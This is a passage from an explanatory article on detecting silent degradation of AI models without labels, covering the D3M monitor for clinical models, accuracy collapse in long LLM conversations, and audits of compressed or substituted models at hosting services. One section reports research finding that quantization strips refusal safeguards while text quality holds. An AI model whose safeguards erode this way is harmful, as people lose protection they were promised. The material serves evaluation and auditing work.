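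The example is a serious difficulty for the staybolt comparison. In World B the model has not changed, and the failure lies in what happens to the patients afterwards, so there is no crack in the model for a tell-tale to reveal.

### How D3M uses disagreement

Any method that works without labels has to assume something about the right answers. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It allows the mix of patients to change but assumes that the right answer for any given set of inputs stays the same.

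Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree about patients who resemble those in the training data but may disagree about others, and when two models disagree about a patient, at least one is wrong. D3M treats an unusual amount of disagreement as a sign that the deployed model may be getting worse.

The first step is to train a model in which one part turns each patient's data into a set of features and a final layer turns those features into a range of plausible scores. The deployed model bases its prediction on the average over that range. Random draws from the range supply alternative predictions.

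The second step measures how much disagreement is normal. D3M takes a batch of m patients from data that resemble the training data but played no part in training. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the batch. For each set k, it calculates the share of patients on whom the set differs from the deployed model:

disagreement(k) = (number of patients with different predictions) / m.

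It keeps only the largest of the 5,000 values, then repeats the process with new batches until it has 1,000 maximums. The process requires no labels.

In deployment, D3M collects data on m new patients and calculates the largest disagreement in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the top α of the 1,000 stored values, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Suppose α is 10%, each batch has 50 patients, and the largest disagreement was 14 or more patients in a tenth of the calibration batches. A disagreement of 17 patients in a new batch would then set off the alarm, but 11 would not.

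D3M does not need to keep the training data, which may contain private medical records. But its alternatives all use the same features, so they are less independent than separately trained models. If the first part of the model discards an important detail, they may all give the same wrong answer. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one at Gettysburg, where scale blocked both kinds of water indicator.

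### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized version of D3M that makes yes-or-no predictions. If the largest possible disagreement between the deployed model and any good alternative has not risen, the false-alarm rate stays close to α, provided the training set was large enough. If it has risen, the chance of detection becomes high as the batch grows.

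The batch size needed for detection is roughly proportional to 1/(ξ − 2e)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any one good alternative and e is the deployed model's original error rate. Poor models are therefore harder to monitor. If ξ is 0.3, a model that was wrong 10% of the time needs about four times as many patients as one that was wrong 5% of the time.

Detection can also fail no matter how large the batch is. If some alternatives already disagreed strongly with the deployed model on the original patients, disagreement on the new batch may not exceed the old maximum. The chance of detection then stays near the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend starting with a more accurate model, which leaves less room for such alternatives.

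The link between disagreement and actual errors is weaker than the paper suggests. If the right answers have not changed and the true rule is among the candidate models, any rise in the deployed model's error rate does mean that at least one good alternative, the true rule itself, disagrees with it more. According to the paper, more disagreement also proves more error if the disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the old and new patients, and ε is a small error allowance. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition can never hold.

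An alarm therefore means that plausible models have begun to disagree, which gives a hospital a reason to collect labels, but the deployed model may still be right. The lack of an alarm doesn't prove the model is safe, because D3M cannot detect a change like the one in World B. If the VA's decline came partly from equally ill veterans staying at home, D3M would probably have missed that part.

### How well D3M detected known failures

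The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets where they knew the model did worse on the new data. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. For cancer in lymph-node images, they tested on images from a hospital that had not supplied training images. The third dataset, CIFAR-10.1, contains photographs of everyday objects and closely resembles the set used for training.

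They compared D3M with seven other methods. One was Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during deployment. The other six look for changes in the data or the model's outputs. The table gives the share of batches from the new data that each method flagged, with α set at 10%.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Six other methods, 50 cases |
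|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 27–98% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 4–68% |
| Lymph nodes | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 23–89% |

D3M worked very well with 200 cases but was less reliable with small batches, where Detectron often did better. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, and the average detection rate fell from 38% with 10 patients to 25% with 20.

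These rates are probably higher than a hospital could expect. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the failures in these datasets, and a hospital has no examples of future failures to tune its monitor on. The researchers also counted only runs in which the false-alarm rate on fresh, unchanged data was below 10%, but that check requires no labels, so a hospital could apply it before using D3M.

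The fourth dataset came from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted death within 14 days. When the researchers trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients over 85, its performance fell and D3M's detection rate rose. The test was easy, since about 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The other methods also detected the change.

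Even a monitor that functions properly creates some work, because a hospital that tested one batch a week at the 10% setting would get about five false alarms a year.

### Alarms that go off for harmless changes

An ordinary drift alarm compares recent inputs with older ones and goes off when the difference passes a threshold. It does not measure whether the change affects the predictions, and with enough patients it can detect differences too small to matter. The ages of the VA's patients have a standard deviation of about 16.5 years. If two groups of 100,000 such patients differed in average age by only six months, the difference would be nearly seven times its standard error. That would be overwhelming statistical evidence of a change, but the change might have almost no effect on a risk score.

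Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on older records from the seven-hospital data and followed it through half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They report on their project page that several methods based on the distance between old and new data raised many alarms. Staff who investigated those alarms would have found a model that still worked, and might have paid less attention to the next alarm.

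Such alarms can also miss harmful changes. On the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, four of the six other methods flagged at most 5% of the 50-image batches, even though the model was less accurate on these photographs. The size of a change in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether it harms the model's accuracy.

### What the FDA has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before they go on sale. It had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues. Monitoring these devices in use has become a larger part of its work, and Kolla and colleagues noted in 2025 that the agency had called for ways to track declines in performance and find their causes.

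A predetermined change control plan makes it easier to repair a model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, explains that the developer describes future changes to the model and the procedure for making them, and can then avoid a new application for each update. The plan helps against a decline in the model's performance only if someone detects the decline.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the FDA included AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. Neither step requires a hospital to measure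 how accurate its models remain.

The most practical step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a patient-safety organization, to build a national monitoring system for medical AI. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that a group of US hospitals will take part and that ECRI will analyze 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish the results in reports and on public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs through March 2027, so if the 12 months start after that, the full results cannot appear before spring 2028.

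Yesil does not explain how the hospitals will determine the right answers. If the system compares only inputs and predictions, it could miss a failure like the one in World B. If it collects patients' outcomes, it will have to separate the model's mistakes from the effects of treatment.

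## Long conversations in which accuracy falls and quality scores do not

A language model can also get worse within a single conversation, even though neither the model nor the outside world has changed. Each reply depends on a growing transcript that includes the model's earlier replies, some of them wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol, a computer engineer at Tarsus University in Turkey, measured this decline in two experiments and tested whether an operator could detect it without knowing the right answers.

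### Keeping track of a warehouse

In the longer experiment, a model must track a changing situation for 100 turns. The situation might be a budget, a laboratory protocol, a project's milestones or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn includes new events and a question, and a separate program calculates the exact answer.

Suppose warehouse B holds 25 crates of a part and receives 40 more at turn 7. At turn 8 the user asks how many it holds, and the right answer is 65. A model that overlooks the delivery answers 25. If 20 crates leave at turn 9, the right answer becomes 45, but a model that relies on its earlier answer of 25 gives 5. The mistake affects every later answer that depends on the same total until something corrects it.

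Questions in a long conversation might also become harder, so Şenol controlled their difficulty. He first tested each model on single questions at 12 difficulty levels, which differed in features such as the number of events and distracting sentences. He used the results to set easy, medium and hard ranges for that model. Each model then had 30 conversations, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 in which difficulty changed on a schedule.

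Each conversation took place in two forms. The model received either the full transcript or only the latest message and a verified state summary, the program's exact record of the situation so far. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
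| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions did not cause the collapse, since it also happened in conversations that stayed easy throughout. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. Over all 100 turns and all levels of difficulty, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the summary than with the full history.

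The summary shortens the text, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies the correct state all at once, so the experiment shows that the remedy works but not which change matters most.

### The cost of keeping the model's own replies

The shorter experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's earlier replies. It used 48 arithmetic word problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one per turn. Three models worked through every problem twice with the same user messages, but only one version of the transcript included the model's earlier replies.

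| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without them | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 16 | 2 |

Only the problems on which the two versions differed can show an effect. GPT-4o-mini had 14 of these, split 12 to 2. If its replies made no difference, each problem would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time, a figure that rises to 2.6% after correcting for testing three models. Llama-4 Scout's split of 6 to 1 could more easily be chance. Mistral-7B's failures were partly visible, because it tended to keep asking for more information after the user had supplied everything.

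In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason for the harm. They asked models to keep a running sum and planted wrong answers in the transcript. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 did well after a long transcript of correct answers but worse after a transcript of mistakes. Language models learn in training to produce likely continuations of text, and after many mistakes another mistake is likely. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

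### How a wrong total earns good scores

The experiments reused three scores that Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, had defined. None of them requires labels.

Consistency measures whether the model gives the same answer when it responds several times to the same conversation. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs whose answers match. With three responses, the score is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if only two do.

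Logical coherence measures whether a reply contradicts itself from one sentence to the next. A second model checks each pair of neighboring sentences, and the score is 1 minus the average contradiction it finds. A one-sentence reply automatically scores 1.

Stability measures how similar the full texts of the repeated responses are. It uses BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning and wording.

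Suppose the model has overlooked the delivery to warehouse B and responds three times with "Warehouse B had 25 crates. None have left. It holds 25." Its consistency and coherence are both 1, and its stability is close to 1, but every answer is wrong. GPT-4o-mini's average scores with the full history followed a similar pattern:

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
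| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after accuracy had collapsed. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. By the end, if the repeated responses were about as accurate as the first, at most 8% of pairs could have agreed on the right answer, so at least seven out of eight matching pairs agreed on a wrong one.

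Consistency is a much better guide to accuracy when the questions are unrelated. Şenol and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two across seven models and four sets of questions. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.08, and Phi-2, the least accurate model, was the most coherent. A model with low confidence in its answer to an isolated question may answer differently each time. In a long conversation, every response starts from the same transcript, so one wrong total in it can produce the same wrong answer every time, which is another common-cause failure. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that the other main types of error detector also work less well on errors that a model repeats consistently.

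### Why no score gave an early warning

Şenol also fed the scores into five standard drift detectors, which look for lasting changes in a stream of numbers. One of them, CUSUM, adds up shortfalls. In its simplest form, the running total after turn t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + r − x(t) − k),

where x(t) is the latest reading, r is the normal level and k is an allowance for chance variation. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. Suppose the normal level is 0.8, the allowance is 0.1 and the threshold is 1. A single reading of 0.5 raises S to 0.2, and normal readings then bring it back to zero. If the readings stay at 0.5, the alarm goes off on the fifth turn.

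The main tests applied the detectors to averages over 20 turns. For each detector, Şenol chose the most sensitive threshold that gave a false alarm in no more than 5% of streams without a scheduled change. A detection had to come within 33 turns of a change. No score qualified as an early warning. To qualify, a score also had to raise an alarm before the alarm on accuracy in the same conversation, keep false alarms within the limit and work across models.

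With the full history, calibration failed because accuracy collapsed even in the conversations where difficulty stayed level. Those conversations could not serve as a normal baseline, just as cracked staybolts cannot be used to learn the ring of a sound one. Most detectors of accuracy could not meet the 5% limit at any threshold, and detectors of the other scores caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

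The state summary removed the collapse and left only the changes in difficulty. Şenol developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. For Llama, a rule based on coherence detected 11 of 18 changes but gave false alarms in 6 of the 12 conversations without a change. For Gemma, it detected 16 of 18 changes and gave false alarms in 3 of the 12.

A design flaw kept the main monitor from raising an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay did little better. Its coherence alarm detected 18 of 54 changes across the three models. In the 14 conversations where both alarms went off, the coherence alarm came first only four times, three of them with GPT-4o-mini.

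### What one conversation can reveal

Some of these misses would have happened even with a good signal, because one conversation contains too few answers. If an alarm goes off when average accuracy falls below a fixed threshold, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about

d = (1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))) / √n,

where p is the normal accuracy, q = p − d is the accuracy after the drop and n is the number of answers. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detection. The table starts from an accuracy of 80% and uses 20 answers from each conversation. The last column gives the approximate results of simulations with the actual detectors, which check repeatedly and so need higher thresholds.

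| Conversations combined | Smallest detectable drop, single check | In simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 10 points |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so a single conversation would often have been too short to detect them. Under the full history, accuracy fell by about 50 points, which could have been detected in one conversation if there had been a healthy period to compare it with.

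Combining data from many conversations reduces chance variation but cannot correct a signal that moves the wrong way. A thousand conversations would only show more precisely that stability had risen. An operator could set an alarm for rising stability, but the replies of a model that has not degraded may also become more alike as it settles into a task.

### Newer models and better harnesses

The models in these experiments were small or old by November 2026. In the longer experiment, consistency and stability were complete only for GPT-4o-mini, although stability also rose for Llama-4 Scout when Şenol replayed the shorter experiment as a stream. He tried to include the newer Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hardest single questions too well for the test. That result does not show how it would perform after 100 turns.

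Some newer models still lose track in long conversations. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had a Claude model read a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and add up the numbers. With the full transcript, the model succeeded in 8 of 30 runs. When they also told it to write a note at every step, it succeeded in all 30. They had turned off the model's extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have helped, as it did for Qwen3.

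*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of long data-analysis tasks. Harder questions may explain part of that fall, since models did worse when they had to revise or undo earlier work.

Models do well on some other long tasks. In *StoreBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran a simulated online store for 365 days and scored 0.97 out of 1, higher than on the benchmark's short tasks. The long runs used a different harness, which condensed old parts of the transcript and let the models reason at length. The harness also made a difference in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests code for simulated 3D worlds. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score after 13 linked steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but it fell much less when the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex.

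Training can help too. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to handle instructions spread over several messages. The models then performed 92% to 100% as well as they did when given all the instructions at once.

### Token entropy as a warning

Şenol did not collect the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Token entropy summarizes how widely those probabilities are spread:

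H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used a sudden rise in average entropy as a sign that a model was losing track of the conversation. When the rise passed a threshold, their program had the model rewrite all the user's messages as one prompt and answer it in a new conversation. GPT-4o's average score on five kinds of task rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to its score of 79.2 when given each task in a single message.

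The resets may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 messages, or once in eight or nine tasks. If that rate was typical of all five kinds of task, resets could have added at most about 12 points, but the score rose by 24. The comparison scores came from an earlier study, so other differences between the two studies may have contributed.

A comparison of reset schedules gives better evidence that entropy was useful. On tasks that required calling other software, Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.5 points with resets triggered by entropy, 8.5 with resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 with random resets. The entropy method also used the fewest resets, so its timing probably helped. Khalid and colleagues do not report how often a rise in entropy coincided with a wrong answer, which an operator would need to know before using entropy as an alarm.

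Entropy has had mixed results as a sign of error on single questions. *ERR+* (2026) found that entropy fell during correct mathematical reasoning and stayed high during incorrect reasoning. But *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often gave short wrong answers with almost no token entropy. One model chose D with an entropy of zero, yet five repeated attempts produced D, A, B, D and C. Repeating the question revealed that uncertainty, but it would not reveal an error if every attempt copied the same wrong total from the transcript.

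Other measures of confidence also do poorly over several turns. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a city from a series of clues. Llama 3.1 8B guessed correctly 15% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 75 percentage points. The best of the five methods they tried on it was off by 35 points. According to *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), confidence can become even less reliable when the user tries to persuade the model.

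### A record kept outside the model

In the warehouse example, a separate program could keep a ledger of the stock. It could send the current totals with each message, as in Şenol's experiment, so that one wrong reply does not carry over into the next. Or it could compare each of the model's answers with the ledger and report any mismatch.

The second use resembles a tell-tale because the wrong answer produces the mismatch, however fluent or consistent it is. But a cracked staybolt leaks without an independent record of what a sound bolt would do. The ledger works only because another system already has the right answer, so it is closer to a supply of labels. If the user only wants the total, the program can give it without the model, so the comparison is more useful when the model does something further with the total, such as writing a purchase order.

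The ledger also has to be independent of the model. If the model turns the user's messages into ledger entries, a delivery it overlooks will be missing from both its answer and the ledger, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

Even a correct record can fail to help. In an earlier set of 30 runs, Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave the model a correct running total calculated by a program. In five runs the model added the last file's number again, because the record did not make clear that the total already included it. After they added a statement of what the total covered, all five runs succeeded. In another test, the model had to alternately add and subtract the numbers, which made a simple total useless. With that record, it succeeded in three of ten 60-file runs, compared with six of ten using the full transcript and five of five when it also kept its own notes.

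Many tasks have no ledger to check against, but the original document can sometimes serve as the check. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to edit a document and then reverse the edit, so that any difference from the original revealed damage. In one task, the model split an organization's accounts into one file per expense category and then merged the files again. After 20 such steps, GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Each step began a new conversation, so the errors carried over in the document instead of the transcript.

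This check needs no labels, but it can miss a mistake that the reverse step undoes. If the model files a travel expense under equipment and later merges the files perfectly, the final document matches the original even though the split was wrong.

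## Compressed or substituted models and tests with known answers

In a long conversation, the model stays the same while its answers get worse. A provider can also change the model and keep selling it under the same name, and customers see only the text that comes back. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifying AI services, lists ways to save money through these changes, such as using a smaller model, skipping some of the model's layers, cutting its reasoning budget or reusing an answer to a similar earlier question.

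Another way to save money is quantization, storing a model's weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the weights have to be rounded. If the values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. This rounding introduces a small error into nearly every weight.

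The serving software can also change the answers while the weights stay the same, as in the Gemma 3 fault. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, received many reports of odd benchmark scores from users of its published weights. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant share of these cases came from wrong settings for how the model picks each token.

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone check them, but few people can run the largest models themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that the smallest recommended setup for Kimi K2 with long inputs needs 16 high-end chips. Most users therefore rent the model from a host and have to trust that the host is running the model it advertises.

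### The same score from different answers

Suppose a model and its compressed version each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. After compression, eight answers change from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right.

| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A compressed or substituted model can get the same test score as the original even though 16 answers have flipped, eight from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. If the eight losses are scattered across subjects, the original may have answered those questions correctly partly by chance, and users lose little. But if they are the test's only eight questions about drug doses, the new model may have lost most of the original's accuracy on that subject, while eight lucky gains in film trivia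 keep the score from dropping.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips in Llama 2 and Yi models, which are now old, across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which used 8-bit weights and 16-bit calculations, caused almost no flips.

The gains nearly match the losses, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one, because models' wrong answers are easier to change. The largest Llama 2 model's top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.758 in probability when it was correct, compared with 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance could change a wrong answer more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

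If the original model got 600 of 1,000 test questions right, those rates would turn 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If between a third and a half of those 53 became correct, the model would gain 18 to 26 right answers. Its score would then fall by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although about 50 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Answers with a small lead flip most easily, so the number of flips probably overstates how much knowledge a model has lost. But not all flips are harmless. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations with the compressed models, the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

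Newer models show the same stable averages. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest drop in accuracy across five models was 3.1 percentage points, and that a standard evaluation would have flagged none of them.

### Which abilities go first

Compression doesn't remove abilities at random. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including quantization and pruning, which deletes some of the weights. They tested 16 short-answer tasks in four formats and described the losses with the formula

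c = e^(−nh),

where c is the share of its above-chance score that a task keeps, h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of that task in that format.

Compression did the least harm when the model chose its answer from a list. Fragility was typically 2.1 times as high when the model had to write its answer in JSON, a strict data format, and 6.5 times as high when it had to write the answer twice in a set template. If a model keeps 95% of its above-chance score when choosing from a list, the formula gives 0.95^2.1, or 90%, for JSON and 0.95^6.5, or 72%, for the template. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so they test models in the format that compression harms least.

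Much of the loss came from replies that did not follow the format. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format were replies that broke the template, and most of those still contained the right answer. A program that expects an exact format could not extract that answer, though a person could.

Models also lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. A model was more likely to still name a country's capital correctly if the capital's name appeared often in a large collection of training text.

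This is the closest parallel so far to the staybolt's tendency to crack near the outer plate. An operator could concentrate test questions on obscure facts and strict formats, where the damage should appear first. However, the order of losses differed between models under GPTQ, a common quantization method, and was less reliable for long tasks such as writing code.

A test in one language can miss losses in another. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that quantization reduced the small Qwen 3.5 4B model's performance by 8% on commonsense questions in Yoruba but by only 1% on those in Swahili.

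The best compression method also depends on what the operator measures. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), compressing one reasoning model with AutoRound lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 for GPTQ. But GPTQ was more likely to keep models reasoning in the expected language.

A model can get a plausible score on a multiple-choice test by favoring one answer letter. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), which studies models whose weights have only three possible values, warns about this. If C is correct on 30 of 100 questions, a model that always picks C scores 30% even if it can't work out any of the answers.

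### Lost safeguards

Quantization can undo some of a model's training to refuse harmful requests without making its text look worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by at most two points, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. The worst was a version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

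Seven of the nine versions came from two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ. None of the 16 versions with roughly five or more bits per weight was among the nine. The largest models had about 7 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much bigger ones. The main quality score measured how closely a reply resembled a reference text, which is a weak test of whether the reply was good. Still, a company that tested only quality could have approved all nine.

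Quantization may also bring back information that developers had removed. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that models could recover up to 83% of the sensitive material they had been trained to forget.

Further training can also weaken safeguards, even when the new examples are harmless, as *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes. A shop that trains a model on its customer-service records could make it better at handling refunds but less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A test limited to refunds would show the improvement but miss the weakened safeguard.

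### Comparing a service with the published weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model and compare its replies with a host's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this without knowing which replies are correct. In the basic version of the test, the auditor gives both systems the same 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and collects an average of ten continuations per prompt from each system.

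The test counts how many positions in two continuations of the same prompt contain the same token (or the same character, if the host returns only text). It then calculates

D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the host) − 2 × (average matches between them).

Suppose two continuations from the reference match in 12 places on average, two from the host match in 14, and a pair with one from each system matches in 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both systems behaved identically, the three averages would be equal apart from chance and D would be close to zero. The auditor compares the reference with itself many times to find out how large D could be by chance.

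In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% for quantized models and for models with a hidden watermark in their text. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (a particular model offered by a particular host) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's Llama weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and 11 did. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would expect fewer than one false alarm. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

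All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. In one published example, Perplexity continued a book citation three times and gave the same publisher and year each time, while the reference model's continuations varied. A reader who saw only one of Perplexity's continuations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited hosts, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

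### Cheaper checks for a change

An audit describes a service on one day, so a customer who wants to know whether it changes later needs a test cheap enough to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages. If a token's average probability moves from 61% to 41% and stays there, the service has probably changed.

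Researchers altered models in known ways and compared how well three methods could distinguish them from the originals. They measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The researchers followed 189 endpoints for up to about four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked several hosts about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. The method works only where a host reveals token probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts.

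*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, so the model's output varies between them even when it is set to always choose the likelier one. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

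If an unchanged model is equally likely to answer a prompt with either of two tokens, it will give three identical replies a quarter of the time, so three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. The chance of an unchanged model doing this on all five prompts used is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The method achieved an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year.

Monitoring over 23 days found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One was confirmed by Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model now went to an entirely different model with 14 billion weights.

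Both methods compare a service with its own earlier behavior, so neither would reveal that a host had used compressed weights from the start. They can also miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers end sooner.

Some audits try to detect substituted models while ignoring harmless adjustments. With 80 replies, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in randomness 8% of the time. It also flagged a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort 61% of the time. An auditor looking for fraud would consider that a false alarm, but a Claude Code user in March 2026 would have wanted to know about the switch.

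### When a different model is not a worse one

Wu and colleagues at Tencent compared DeepSeek's official service for its V4 Flash model with six other hosts. They sent each service 12 prompts asking for a simple random choice, such as picking one of several digits, and repeated each prompt 50 times. The 600 requests per service cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's prices. All six hosts differed from the official service.

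The researchers also gave every host 198 difficult science questions and 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete work on a computer by typing commands. The hosts scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on the science questions, but their Terminal-Bench results varied much more.

| Host | Difference from official output | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | 0.00 | 53.9% |
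| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 37.1% |
| Ark | 0.16 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 50.6% |

The size of the difference did not predict performance well. Aliyun's output differed most, yet it completed nearly as many tasks as the official service. DigitalOcean completed the fewest, although its output differed much less. Each completion rate is based on only 89 tasks and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so many of these gaps could be due to chance.

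DigitalOcean's low score may not reflect the model's ability either. Of its 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which a slow server could cause even with an exact copy of the weights. Its results fell sharply on longer tasks, but the other hosts' results did too.

A crew that sees a tell-tale leaking has grounds to replace the bolt, while a customer who notices a change in a model's output has grounds to run a test with known answers.

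### Known answers for hosts and quiet alarms

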